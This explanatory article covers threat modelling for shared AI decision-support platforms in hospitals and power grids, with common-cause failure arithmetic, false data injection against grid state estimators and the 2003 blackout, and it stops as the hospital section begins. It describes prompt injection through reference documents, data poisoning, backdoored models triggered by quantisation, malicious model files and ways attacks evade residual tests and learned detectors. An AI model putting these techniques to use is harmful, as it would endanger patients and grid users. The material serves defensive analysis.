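# Shared AI decision-support platforms in safety-critical systems: threat models and error propagation

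## What a shared platform is and how one fault reaches several functions

A shared AI decision-support platform is one computer system that uses the same data, models, user accounts or software updates for several tasks, called functions, and produces output that people or other programs use to make decisions. A hospital may run one that suggests drug doses, warns of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), ranks scans by urgency and drafts discharge letters. A grid operator may use one to forecast demand, plan maintenance and work out what would happen if a line failed, which engineers call contingency analysis. Unlike direct control, in which a computer opens a valve or trips a breaker itself, decision support leaves the action to a person such as a nurse or dispatcher. That person may have little time to question the output, and in some installations the output goes first to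 another program.

Organisations share systems to save money and keep records consistent, but an error in a shared part can reach every function that relies on it. So can a compromise, in which an attacker controls or alters part of the platform without authorisation. The consequence radius of a fault or compromise is the set of functions and people it can affect. A wrong number in a drug table that every ward uses has a larger radius than a wrong entry in one patient's file.

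AI also changes what an attacker may want. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a review from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes a shift from the traditional aims of gaining privileges and moving through a network to manipulating the AI's output. An intruder can slow the system, flood its users with false alarms or lower its accuracy, and the damage can cascade to dependent systems.

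### Five layers that functions can have in common

The shared parts fall into five layers: data, models, accounts and permissions, software updates, and the interface where people read the output. *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, lists mostly the same parts as places where high-risk AI systems fail. It also lists the "glue code" that passes data between components, and says that most real failures begin there rather than in the model, but gives no count. Glue code is installed and changed through updates, so it belongs in the update layer.

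The data layer contains patient records, sensor readings, training sets and the documents that a language model searches before it answers. An attacker who can write to it could change a patient's recorded weight or add a false page to the reference library. Altering training or reference data so that a model gives wrong outputs is called data poisoning, and prompt injection is hiding instructions in content that a language model reads and then follows. Altered data affects every function that reads it. A false weight would affect the dosing advice and any risk score that uses body size, but not the ranking of scans. Blocking data can also do harm. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on systems that combine several AI models, points out that an attack on the availability of a document store can leave the model answering from stale information.

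An attacker could alter the model layer's weights (the learned numbers), alarm thresholds or standing instructions. A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger activates it. Smith and Ingram describe an experiment in which a yellow square on a stop sign made a model read it as a speed limit. Such a model can pass ordinary tests because the test data are unlikely to contain the trigger. Engineers also often compress a model by reducing the precision of its weights so that it fits on smaller hardware, and researchers have used the side effects of that step as the trigger. A hospital that tests the full model but installs the compressed one could therefore miss the backdoor. If four functions are thin layers over the same language model, an alteration to that model affects all four.

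Both people and programs have accounts on the platform, and each account's permissions determine what it can change. RAND's list of common failures includes overly broad service permissions, shared credentials and missing audit trails. An attacker who steals an account can reach whatever that account can access. A ward clerk's login might expose one department's bed list, while an administrator's login may give access to the data, the models and the logs that would have shown the intrusion.

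Updates reach every function at about the same time, and computers install them because they come from a trusted source. Smith and Ingram describe a case from late 2022 in which an attacker uploaded a malicious package named "torchtriton" to the public index of Python software. Developers' test versions of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, depended on a legitimate package of the same name from another index, but the installer gave priority to the public index. The malicious package stole usernames, system settings and files. It did not alter any model's results, but code that arrives this way presumably could. Model files can also bring in code. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public repository. These models exploited a weakness that lets a file run commands when someone loads it.

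Finally, an attacker could tamper with the interface, hiding a warning, swapping milligrams for micrograms or reordering a list of urgent cases without changing the underlying calculation. Every function whose output staff read on that screen is exposed. If several functions send alerts to one list, a flood of false alarms from one can bury the true alarms from the others. RAND also warns against passing outputs directly into other systems without validation, which in effect makes one function's output part of another's data layer.

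An attacker can combine weaknesses in different layers. Banerjee and colleagues sketch an attack that requires only the ability to type a query. A crafted prompt triggers a bug in a software library, and the bug causes rapid repeated access to one area of memory. The resulting electrical disturbance flips bits in the neighbouring area, where the model's weights are stored, and the altered model then misclassifies objects. Listing each layer's weaknesses separately would not reveal this path, which is a reason to trace attacks from end to end.

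### How to build a threat model

A threat model states who may attack, what they can reach and change, which harms follow and which controls could prevent them. For a shared platform, analysts start with the functions and the harms, before looking at software. For the hospital above, they would list overdoses, missed sepsis, late reading of an urgent scan and false discharge instructions, and rank them by severity and by how likely staff are to notice. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCE Phase 1* (2023) describes a method for critical infrastructure that also starts with the worst events that cyber sabotage could cause. The method's four phases are consequence prioritization, system-of-systems analysis, consequence-based targeting, and mitigations and protections (Idaho National Laboratory, 2021). The full exercise takes 9 to 12 months, with several site visits, so few organisations will repeat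 it for each new function.

The analysts then draw a data-flow diagram showing which tables each function reads, which models it calls and where it writes. On the diagram they mark trust boundaries, where data or commands pass from one party's control to another's. Industrial security standards use the term "zones" for groups of equipment and "conduits" for the links between them. The diagram often matters more than any later step because it can reveal that two functions with different managers and screens read the same table.

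Attackers also differ in their position relative to the system. An outside supplier can alter a model or an update before it arrives. Someone who writes content that the system reads, such as a referral letter or a technical manual, can influence the model and may not even have an account. An ordinary user can enter queries and some records, while an administrator can change nearly everything. Banerjee and colleagues grade attackers by access, from remote use of the software, through privileged software access and the ability to observe or disturb the hardware by digital commands, up to physical possession of the machine. They also list the parties an operator has to trust, including the hardware maker, the platform owner, the owners of the data and the model, and the software developers. Both position and access matter because a person's job title does not determine what they can reach.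 For example, a cloud provider's technician may have deeper access than the hospital's own head of computing.

After defining the attacker, the analysts trace each compromise to every function it reaches. Suppose the author of a reference document inserts a false dosing table. The dosing function retrieves the table and recommends too much of a drug. An automated pharmacy check uses the same library and approves the dose. The discharge function then copies the dose into a letter to the patient's family doctor. The check missed the error because it relied on the same false table as the recommendation. An independent check does not rely on the data, model or code it is checking, and analysts use tracing to find out whether a check meets that definition.

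For each path, the analysts then list what would detect or stop it. The most useful result of a threat model is a path to serious harm that has no such safeguard. To guard against the false table, the hospital could keep a provenance record of where each document came from and who has changed it. It could also set maximum doses in the infusion pumps from a separate source. It could use isolation, which limits access, data flow or computing resources to keep a fault in one part from reaching another. For example, an author of discharge templates would be unable to write to the drug library. Cars and aircraft take isolation further, with partitions between functions on one computer. The hospital could also keep a fallback, a simpler way of working that stays available when the platform is wrong or down, such as a printed drug guide and staff who still know how to use it.

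### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Engineers dealt with shared parts long before AI, especially in nuclear power. A reactor might have two cooling pumps so that it stays safe if one fails, but a flood that reaches both can disable them together. This is a common-cause failure, in which two or more components fail from one shared cause. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, lecture material by Rausand and Lundteigen at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, splits the cause into a root cause, such as a design error, and a coupling factor, which exposes several components to that root cause. Examples of coupling factors include shared software, maintenance staff, procedures and location. On a shared platform, each of the five layers can be a coupling factor.

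Common-cause failures and cascades need different remedies. If the dosing function and the pharmacy check both go wrong because they use the same corrupted drug table, they have failed from a common cause, and separate data would help. An error cascades when the dosing function alone goes wrong and the discharge letter copies its answer. In that case, a check is needed between one function and the next.

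K. N. Fleming introduced the most widely used model of common-cause failure in 1975. It divides a component's failure rate, λ, into an independent part and a common part:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. Put differently, if a component has just failed, beta is the probability that the cause is a common one. Now take two functions that each fail with probability 0.001 in some period. If their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.000001, which is one in a million. With beta at 0.1, the calculation is:

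(0.9 × 0.001)² + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00000081 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.0001

That is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the figure for independent failures. Almost all of it comes from the common part, so improving the independent part hardly changes it. Even a beta of 0.005 gives about six in a million, six times the independent figure.

Adding more copies does not help much either. Rausand and Lundteigen compare two safety systems whose components engineers test at regular intervals τ. One system has two components and needs only one to work; the other has three and needs two. Their average probabilities of failing when called upon are roughly:

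One of two: [(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

Two of three: [(1 − β)λτ]² + βλτ / 2

The last term is the same in both. If λτ is 0.002, so that a single component fails on demand with probability 0.001, and beta is again 0.1, the results are about 0.000101 and 0.000103. The voting arrangement makes almost no difference because, in this model, a common cause disables every component at once. Engineers can reduce the common term by testing more often or lowering beta.

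A beta of 0.1 is high but plausible. The checklist in IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, gives values from 0.005 to 0.05 for the logic units that decide when to act, and from 0.01 to 0.1 for sensors and final elements such as valves. An older checklist, published by Humphreys in 1987, ranges from 0.001 for the best designs to 0.30 for the worst, and poor separation alone adds nearly 0.05. Rausand and Lundteigen caution that many of the questions in the IEC checklist are ambiguous and that the points it assigns seem somewhat arbitrary.

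Applying Fleming's model to an AI platform takes it further from its intended use. It describes identical components doing the same job, but a sepsis warning and a dosing function do different jobs, so a fault in the AI model they share might affect one and not the other. The IEC ranges are also not based on experience with machine learning. Buying AI models from different suppliers does not guarantee independence, because the models can still make the same mistakes. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows how wrong a safety case can be when it multiplies two small probabilities without accounting for what the functions share.

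### Attackers do not fail at random

The beta factor describes faults that occur without intent. Brown and Cox (2011) explain in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* why such probabilities do not apply to attacks by someone who studies the target first. They were responding to Ezell and colleagues, who had argued that judging the probability of an attack was not fundamentally different from judging the probability of an engineering failure.

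An attacker, unlike a storm, can adapt to a risk assessment. In one example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker knows the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they seldom work. He therefore chooses the third, so the two attacks that the experts thought most likely have a probability of zero.

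Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem, as another example in the same paper shows. An attacker can attack target A, with a 30% chance of success, or target B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can spend his whole budget on one target, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or split it, which cuts the deaths at either target to 200,000. If the attacker's research can barely shift the odds, he will prefer B, and the defender should protect B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on B will work, there is a 40% chance that he learns it will fail and turns to A. Protecting B alone then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. The best defence thus depends on what the attacker can learn, which the defender may not know.

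Brown and Cox wrote about terrorism, not software, but their argument implies by inference that beta is not informative about a deliberate attack on a shared platform. At a beta of 0.1, nine failures in ten stay within one function, but an attacker who wants to hit several functions will look for the part they share. Once he controls it, he can affect every function that depends on it, whatever value of beta the maintenance records gave. Whether he can gain control remains uncertain, and years of running without a fault are poor evidence on that.

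Brown and Cox mention decision trees and game trees as ways to model attackers. When the defender cannot determine the probabilities, they recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across all the probabilities consistent with what the defender knows. For a platform, this is a reason to assume that someone will compromise the shared part, and to spend on limiting which functions the attacker can then reach.

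### The CSIRO framework and its grid scenario

The most direct attempt to describe this kind of spread for current AI is an August 2026 review from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) study what happens when operators of critical infrastructure adopt large general-purpose models, and they describe the risk along five dimensions. Capability emergence covers the new abilities that AI gives attackers and defenders. Infiltration pathways are the ways in through data, models and suppliers. Cross-system propagation is the spread of a failure through shared models, data flows and automated decisions. Control authority concerns who really decides when people trust the machine too much or cannot keep up with it. Response capacity is an organisation's ability to detect, contain and recover from an incident. An incident may involve all five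 dimensions at once, and they are not stages in a fixed order.

They call the spread itself cross-system cascade risk, and define it as the possibility that a local failure, compromise or wrong decision involving AI moves beyond its origin into other infrastructure systems through technical, informational, organisational, service or supply-chain dependencies. They add that such paths may not appear in models of purely physical dependence. For example, a map of power lines and substations does not show that two control rooms use the same language model. The definition is broader than the engineers' notion of a cascade because it also includes common causes, such as a single altered model that reaches many operators at once.

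The framework's example is a hypothetical transmission operator that has bought an AI assistant for sorting incidents, planning maintenance and supporting operational decisions. The assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the layout of the grid, suppliers' advisories and internal procedures. An attacker compromises one of those sources upstream, or a model update. During a stressful period, the assistant recommends a diagnostic or switching action that is unsafe but plausible. The operator on duty is short of time, fatigued by alarms and lacking some relevant information, and accepts the advice because it looks consistent with procedure. Even if the action damages nothing directly, it can change protection settings, assumptions about which plants will run, or the order in which engineers look for faults, and so put more strain on neighbouring systems. Meanwhile,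 other tools reuse the same wrong information, which delays containment and complicates recovery.

Thapa and colleagues argue persuasively that the labels a security team could apply to parts of this story (prompt injection, data poisoning or supplier compromise) do not explain how a bad document became a grid problem. The document did harm because several tools relied on it and because human review had weakened under pressure. For high-risk actions, Thapa and colleagues prefer what they call bounded deployment, which deliberately limits an AI system's authority, its connections and how far the consequences of its actions can spread. It includes narrow permissions, human approval and a way to undo changes. They also caution that provenance records show where a component came from and whether anyone has altered it, but do not prove that it behaves safely.

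The framework is detailed, but the evidence behind it is limited. It is a qualitative synthesis of published work, the grid scenario is invented, and the paper measures no cascades. The authors assigned 157 of the 226 records they kept to capability emergence and only 23 to cross-system propagation, where they call the evidence "comparatively sparse". They attribute the gap to the difficulty of observing such cascades, and warn that the counts reflect what researchers have published, not how often incidents occur. The framework is therefore useful for deciding what a threat model should look for, but not for estimating how likely or how large a cascade would be.

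### The case for sharing

Separate systems have serious faults of their own. Each needs its own patches, passwords and monitoring, and a small department may do all of these badly. Records become inconsistent, so that an allergy appears in one system but not in another. Every link between systems is a place where data can be lost or an intruder can enter. With a single platform, an organisation can put its best security staff in one place, where they can watch one set of logs and correct an error once for everybody.

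Some evidence from American hospitals supports this. *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?* (2025), from Temple University's Translational Research Center, summarises a study by Sunil Wattal and colleagues of more than 3,000 hospitals between 2010 and 2015. Joining a health information exchange, a network for sharing patient records, lowered a hospital's probability of a data breach by 35%. The researchers compared changes at hospitals that joined with changes at those that did not, and used further statistical methods to account for differences between the two groups. Hospitals also adopted more security software after joining, and the benefit was larger in states with laws on the security of exchanges, which suggests that common rules and added investment reduced the risk.

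How an organisation shares seems to matter as much as whether it does. Texas McCombs' *‘Good Complexity’ Can Make Hospital Networks More Cybersecure* reports a study of 445 multihospital groups from 2009 to 2017, by Hüseyin Tanriverdi and two co-authors. The groups with the most varied and unstructured exchanges between their hospitals were 29% more likely than average to suffer a breach. A central platform that standardised data and security settings would cut breaches by up to 47% in the most complicated groups. Tanriverdi attributes this to the platform leaving fewer points of access and hardening those that remain.

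Both studies count data breaches, and neither concerns AI platforms or measures how far a wrong output travels. They are evidence of how often attackers get in, but not of the consequence radius once they have. A made-up example shows why the difference matters. Suppose ten functions run on ten separate systems, each with a 2% chance of compromise in a year. On average the organisation loses 0.2 functions a year. Suppose instead that all ten share one platform, where better security lowers the chance of compromise by 35%, to 1.3%, but a compromise takes all ten functions. The average loss falls to 0.13 functions a year, but the chance of losing all ten in the same year rises to 1.3%, from a negligible level if the separate systems failed independently.

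Which arrangement is safer depends on whether losing ten functions at once is worse than losing one function on ten separate occasions. For a hospital it usually is, because staff use the systems that still work to cover for one that has failed. Isolating functions from one another within the platform can lower the 1.3% while keeping much of the benefit of shared security, and a fallback that staff have practised makes the loss of all ten functions easier to manage.

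## Power grids: false measurements in the state estimator

Power grid control rooms were shared platforms long before anyone added AI to them. Meters at substations and power plants report voltages and power flows to a control centre, where a program called the state estimator combines them into one estimate of the grid's state. Several functions use this estimate. Contingency analysis uses it to list the overloads that each possible line failure would cause. Dispatch software uses that list and the estimated demand to calculate how much each power plant should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost. In regions with electricity markets, the same calculation sets the price at each location.

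### How the estimator works

Operators cannot simply read the state of the grid off the meters, because meters are noisy, some fail, and not every line has one. They need to know the voltage at each bus, a point where lines, generators and customers connect. Voltage in an alternating-current (AC) grid has a magnitude and an angle, and power flows mainly from buses with larger angles to buses with smaller ones. The simplest model, which engineers call the DC model, ignores the magnitudes and treats the flow on a line as proportional to the difference in angle between its ends. In matrix form:

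z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings and x the list of n unknown angles. The matrix H describes how the lines connect and how easily each one carries power, and e is the error in the meters. There are more readings than unknowns: a standard test grid with 300 buses has 1,122 meters. The estimator picks the angles that fit the readings best, giving more weight to accurate meters:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

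W is a diagonal matrix, and each entry is the reciprocal of the variance of one meter's error.

The surplus readings also make a check possible. If the meters are right, the readings that the estimate implies, Hx̂, will be close to the actual ones. The difference between the two is the residual, and the software reports bad data when its size exceeds a threshold τ:

‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ

Engineers choose τ to give an acceptable rate of false alarms, using a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom if the meter errors are normally distributed. The test works well for a broken meter because the meter's reading disagrees with those of nearby meters. In the simplest procedure, the software removes the reading with the largest residual and reruns the estimate, repeating both steps until the remaining readings pass the test.

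### How false readings pass the check

The test assumes that bad readings will disagree with one another. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, the full version of a paper they first presented in 2009, showed that an attacker can choose false readings that agree. The attacker adds a vector a to the readings, where a = Hc and c is any set of errors the attacker wants in the angles. The new readings are:

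z + Hc = H(x + c) + e

The grid would produce exactly these readings if its true state were x + c. The estimator therefore returns x̂ + c, and the residual is:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This residual is the same as before the attack. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large c is. Lowering the threshold does not help, because any threshold that rejects the false readings would also reject the original ones. The residual test is not an independent check on the estimate, because it uses the same readings and the same H.

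A grid with three buses shows how this works. The buses form a triangle, each line has a reactance (its opposition to alternating current) of 1, and bus 1 is the reference, with its angle set to zero. The flows are then:

f12 = −θ2

f13 = −θ3

f23 = θ2 − θ3

Three meters measure two unknowns, which leaves one consistency check: f12 + f23 must equal f13. Suppose the true flows are 30, 20 and 50 megawatts, with angles scaled so that one unit of difference drives one megawatt.

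| Case | f12 | f23 | f13 | f12 + f23 − f13 | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 | Passes |
| Attacker alters f12 alone | 42 | 20 | 50 | 12 | Fails |
| Attacker alters f12 and f23 | 42 | 8 | 50 | 0 | Passes |
| f12 and f13 protected, attacker alters f23 | 30 | 8 | 50 | −12 | Fails |

When the attacker alters f12 alone, least squares spreads the mismatch of 12 evenly across the three readings and estimates flows of 38, 16 and 54. Each estimate differs from its reading by 4, so the operator can tell that something is wrong but not which meter is wrong. When the attacker raises f12 by 12 and lowers f23 by 12, the mismatch disappears. This is the attack a = Hc with c = (−12, 0). The estimated demand at bus 2, which is the flow in minus the flow out, rises from 10 to 34 megawatts without triggering an alarm.

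Protecting f12 and f13 is enough to block these attacks because those two readings determine both angles, which in turn determine f23. Protecting f13 alone would not be enough, since the attack in the third row doesn't change f13. In a larger grid, the operator has to protect a set of meters that determines every unknown, which takes at least n meters. In the 300-bus grid, that is about 300 of the 1,122 meters.

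An extra measurement also makes the attack harder. If the control centre has a trustworthy reading of 80 megawatts from a generator at bus 1, then f12 + f13 must equal 80, and the attack in the third row fails. The attacker now has to alter all three flows, for example to 42, −4 and 38. Total demand stays at 80, but the estimate puts 46 megawatts at bus 2 and 34 at bus 3, when the true figures are 10 and 70. Attacks on realistic grids similarly change where demand appears on the operator's screen without changing the total.

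Liu and colleagues tested how many meters an attacker needs to control, using five standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses. The attacker needed only four meters in every grid to cause an error without choosing which one, and an ordinary PC took about a tenth of a second to find those four in the largest grid. The number is small because each bus connects to few others, so a change in one angle affects few readings. In the 300-bus grid, the attacker needed at most 27 meters to put a chosen error into any single angle, and 60 to 140 to do so for ten angles at once. When the attacker controlled a random 30% of the meters instead of choosing them, the chance that any undetected attack existed was only about 0.6 in the 300-bus grid and 0.1 in the 118-bus grid.

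### One false estimate in contingency analysis, dispatch and prices

A wrong angle does no harm until another function uses it. In *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) simulated the consequences of such use on a synthetic grid of 2,000 buses laid out over Texas. N-1 reliability requires a grid to keep running without overloads after it loses any one component. The simulated attacker wants to overload a particular line and has all the control centre's information, including its software settings.

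Before the attack, no line carries more than 90% of its limit, but 25 lines or transformers would exceed that level if some other line failed. The attacker picks one of the 25, calculates c and replaces the readings. The control centre knows what each power plant is producing, so the false readings appear as changes in estimated demand. In the main example, estimated demand at each bus changes by up to 10%, but the estimated total stays the same.

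The dispatch software then responds to the false demand. Because the target line appears to have spare capacity, the software adjusts the plants' output, which sends more power through the line. The real flow rises when the plants follow these instructions. The attacker must also falsify the next set of readings, because the true ones would reveal the problem.

When the operator runs contingency analysis again, it shows no violations. In reality, the target line would carry 112.2% of its short-term limit (111.0% according to a table in the same paper) if a certain other line failed, and four more lines would exceed their limits. Dispatch created this danger and contingency analysis missed it because both used the same false estimate, so an operator who checked one against the other would find that they agreed.

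The simulation also showed that such an attack is hard. It caused overloads for only 8 of the 25 targets, most by less than 10%, and only after another line had failed. Chu and colleagues also tried to overload the five busiest lines in normal operation, and failed even when they let the attacker shift demand by 90%. A simpler attack, which ignored the dispatch software's safety constraints, had no effect on the target's real flow. The constraints keep lines well below their limits, so false demand often doesn't affect the result of the calculation.

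False measurements can distort market prices even when no line is overloaded. In many markets, the price at a bus is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there. A full line cannot carry more cheap power to the far side, so the price there rises. Mohammad (2018), in *Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid*, argues that an attacker could alter selected line-flow readings to change which lines appear congested, and so move prices to suit bids placed earlier. In an invented example, a line from a plant charging $20 per megawatt-hour falsely appears full, so the market operator calls on a $50 plant beyond it. A trader holding a contract that pays the price difference between the two locations gains $30 per megawatt-hour.

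*Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2021) cites separate studies of false data in two other functions, automatic generation control, which adjusts plants every few seconds, and remedial action schemes, which disconnect equipment when preset conditions occur. These functions often read measurements directly, so they share meters with dispatch even where they do not share the estimator. They also act automatically, so an experienced operator has no chance to notice something odd first.

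### Could an attacker do this in practice?

Liu and colleagues wrote that real-world constraints strictly limit the attack, and they did not claim that grids were in immediate danger. One constraint is that the attacker must know H, which depends on the grid's layout. The layout changes with every repair and unexpected outage, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Later research has relaxed this requirement. The *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* cites attacks that work with incomplete information about the network, and a "blind" attack that uses a statistical approximation in place of H. An intruder already inside the control centre's systems may also find H stored next to the readings.

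Access to the meters is the second obstacle, because many of them are inside guarded substations. Four meters are enough to cause an arbitrary error, but one that is useful to the attacker takes far more. In one attack that Chu and colleagues simulated, the attacker had to falsify the angles at 250 buses, which meant controlling the readings in an area of more than 800 buses, almost half the grid. An attacker is unlikely to break into that many substations, but Liu and colleagues point out that readings can also be altered on their way to the estimator or in the computers that store them. If all the readings pass through one database, an attacker could need only one account with permission to change them, instead of hundreds of break-ins. This is an inference from the design that neither study tested. It implies that meters have to sign their readings so that the control centre can verify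 them, because guarding a meter is little help if someone can edit its reading later.

A third objection is that operators' estimators generally use the full AC equations, and an attack designed with the simpler DC model will not usually pass the AC test. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, constructed an attack for the AC model on a 14-bus grid with 72 readings and 27 unknowns. The attacker picks a false but physically possible state xₐ and adds a = h(xₐ) − h(x), where h is the nonlinear counterpart of H. The residual again stays the same. The AC equations therefore require an attacker to know more, but they do not remove the weakness.

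Chu and colleagues raise the most practical doubt. The overloads they study appear only after another line fails, so the attacker must wait for a failure or cause one. Someone able to trip power lines could shut down the grid directly, without false data. An overloaded line also takes time to heat up, and operators may fix the original fault before it trips. These objections are convincing for a grid with comfortable margins and working software. They are less so when lines are already failing, because operators then depend on contingency analysis to judge how much margin is left.

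### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area with about 50 million people in the north-eastern and midwestern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how overgrown trees brought down power lines in Ohio while monitoring tools were out of action at both FirstEnergy, the utility whose lines failed, and MISO, which oversaw grid reliability in the region.

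At about 12:15, MISO's state estimator produced a result with an unacceptably large mismatch because its model still included a line that had gone out of service. An analyst corrected the model and had a good result by 13:00. While looking for the fault, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he went to lunch without switching it back on. Staff discovered this at about 14:40. By then another line, Stuart-Atlanta, had touched a tree and failed, but the model still included it. An operator mistakenly said that the line was in service, and a system engineer spent about 20 minutes trying to get a solution on that basis. The estimator and contingency analysis returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade of failures began.

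The Stuart-Atlanta line was in southern Ohio, and its loss had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid. According to the Task Force, the loss mattered only because the line's wrong status kept MISO's estimator from working. The fault therefore affected FirstEnergy through the software that was supposed to warn it. After a large FirstEnergy generating unit shut down at 13:31, the loss of one more major line would overload others, but MISO could not determine this without a working estimator.

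FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. The rest of the control system kept collecting valid data, but operators relied on alarms to learn what had changed, and they had no warning that the alarms had stopped. At 14:41 the main server running the alarm software failed. Its programs, including the stalled alarm process, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed in one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. The pens on some paper charts kept drawing the last valid value as a flat line. Computer staff received automatic pages about the servers and restarted one at 15:08, but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working. They first heard about the alarm problem at 15:42.

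Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's main transmission lines touched trees and failed. The operators had no alarms for any of them, but they did receive independent information. AEP, a neighbouring utility with its own instruments at the other end of one of the lines, had called at 14:32 to report that the line had tripped and reconnected. The report was correct, but FirstEnergy's operator judged it against the faulty system, found no record of the event, and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. Other calls came from MISO, a nuclear plant and FirstEnergy's own field staff.

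The accident resembles a false-data attack in that one wrong input disabled several kinds of warning. But MISO's readings were right and its model of the grid was wrong, so the mismatch was large and the staff knew they had a problem. False readings of the form a = Hc would have produced a normal-looking result and given them no reason to investigate. FirstEnergy's alarm failure was closer to such an attack, because the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that conditions were normal. An intruder could presumably stall an alarm process while tampering with something else, though the official account describes no such attack.

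### Learned estimators and attack detectors

Some researchers hope to replace or supplement least squares with machine learning. In *Robust Power System State Estimation using Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2025) built the laws of power flow into a neural network that estimates the state of a transmission grid. They report up to about 83% higher accuracy than traditional machine-learning models on unseen parts of the training dataset and about 65% better performance on unrelated data. When they simulated data manipulation at one critical bus, their network was up to about 93% more accurate than an equivalent network without the physics.

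These comparisons are with other learned models, so they do not show an advantage over the least-squares estimators that operators use. Physical laws offer limited protection against the attack described above, because its false readings obey them. A network might still resist the attack if it has learned which states are usual for the grid and the false state is unusual.

A learned detector checks for signs of an attack without replacing the estimator. *Graph Machine Learning* (2026), a review of models whose structure follows the layout of the grid, describes a detector by Boyaci and colleagues that outperformed earlier ones on test grids of 14, 118 and 300 buses. The review lists attackers who adapt to the detector as an open problem. Hoque and colleagues examined that problem and found that the usual tests overstate how well detectors perform.

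Their main detector was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It used 1,529 half-second samples of meter readings and network traffic, covering normal operation and five kinds of attack. They scored it by macro-F1, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. With the samples in random order, the score was 0.96. When they trained on earlier samples and tested on later ones, as control-room operators would have to, it fell to 0.88. Random order inflates the score because neighbouring half-seconds from one recording appear in both the training and test data.

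Inputs designed to fool the detector cut the score to 0.67 in one test and 0.34 in another. Hoque and colleagues say that nobody could produce those inputs on a real grid, so the figures are a worst case. But a further attack that used only physically possible readings exposed the same kind of weakness on a simulated 14-bus grid.

The data available to the detector affected detection more than the type of model did. On real traffic in IEC-104, a protocol that control centres use to communicate with substations, a detector that read only network data caught 87% to 98% of attacks that changed the structure of the messages, but only 11% to 35% of attacks that changed the values inside them. Its features came from message headers, which do not contain the values, so a better model could not have recovered them. On the simulated 14-bus grid, a false vector a = Hc was not detected in network headers,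 message contents or physical measurements.

The most promising results came from comparing the estimated state with the grid's past behaviour. Hoque and colleagues tried two tests. One forecasts the next state and flags sudden departures from the forecast, but an attacker can defeat it by introducing the error slowly. The other learns which combinations of angles and voltages occur in normal operation and flags states outside that pattern, however slowly they arrive. On a 118-bus grid, with both tests set for a false-alarm rate of 5%, the second test detected every attack that moved the estimate by 0.05 degrees or more per step. At 0.02 degrees per step, it detected 48% of attacks, while the forecasting test detected 14%.

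An attacker can also get around the second test by choosing a false state that fits the normal pattern. The test also depends on its records of normal operation. If those records are in the same database as the live readings, an intruder with write access might gradually train the test to accept false states. This is an inference from how the test learns, but it is a reason to store the training history under separate permissions.

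### What control rooms use, and where language models might fit

The tools in routine use are older than this research. Hoque and colleagues describe least squares with a residual test as standard practice, and Chu and colleagues report that modern control centres typically run state estimation, contingency analysis and dispatch in sequence. In 2003, according to the Task Force, some control areas still had no state estimator and many did not run contingency analysis in real time. MISO considered its own state estimator and real-time contingency analysis to be still under development.

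The evidence on language models is much weaker. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical control-room assistant, but they warn that infrastructure organisations are adopting generative AI faster than they are learning to assure it, and that some use is unofficial. Staff may use a public chatbot for troubleshooting or incident analysis without security review or logging, a practice known as shadow AI. A threat model that covers only approved software would omit this practice.

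An assistant that summarises the state estimate would repeat any false data in it, and a fluent explanation might make the operator less likely to question the numbers. However, FirstEnergy's staff had most of the clues they needed in 2003, spread across phone calls, pager alerts from servers and readings from a neighbouring utility's instruments. A program that gathered such reports and flagged where they contradicted the control system might have helped. It would have needed to receive the reports directly from people and instruments outside the control system, and to keep working when the control system's servers failed.

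## Hospitals: tampering with clinical AI that many departments use

Hospital departments can share the AI model that writes their answers, and a hospital may keep the same model for months. The functions in a grid control room also share one estimate, but software recalculates it every few minutes. If an attacker alters the hospital's model or inserts an instruction into the text it reads, the output can look like ordinary medical advice. Clinical text also lacks the equations that a state estimator uses to detect a broken meter.

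### One model behind several tasks

A general-purpose language model takes in text and returns text, so a hospital can add a function with little more than a new standing instruction and permission to read another part of the patient record. For triage, the software might send the model a patient's complaint and vital signs and ask how urgent the case is. For a summary, it would send the old notes, and for medication advice, it would send the drug list and passages from a guideline. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can also describe scans. The emergency department, the wards, radiology and the pharmacy may all depend on the same model weights.

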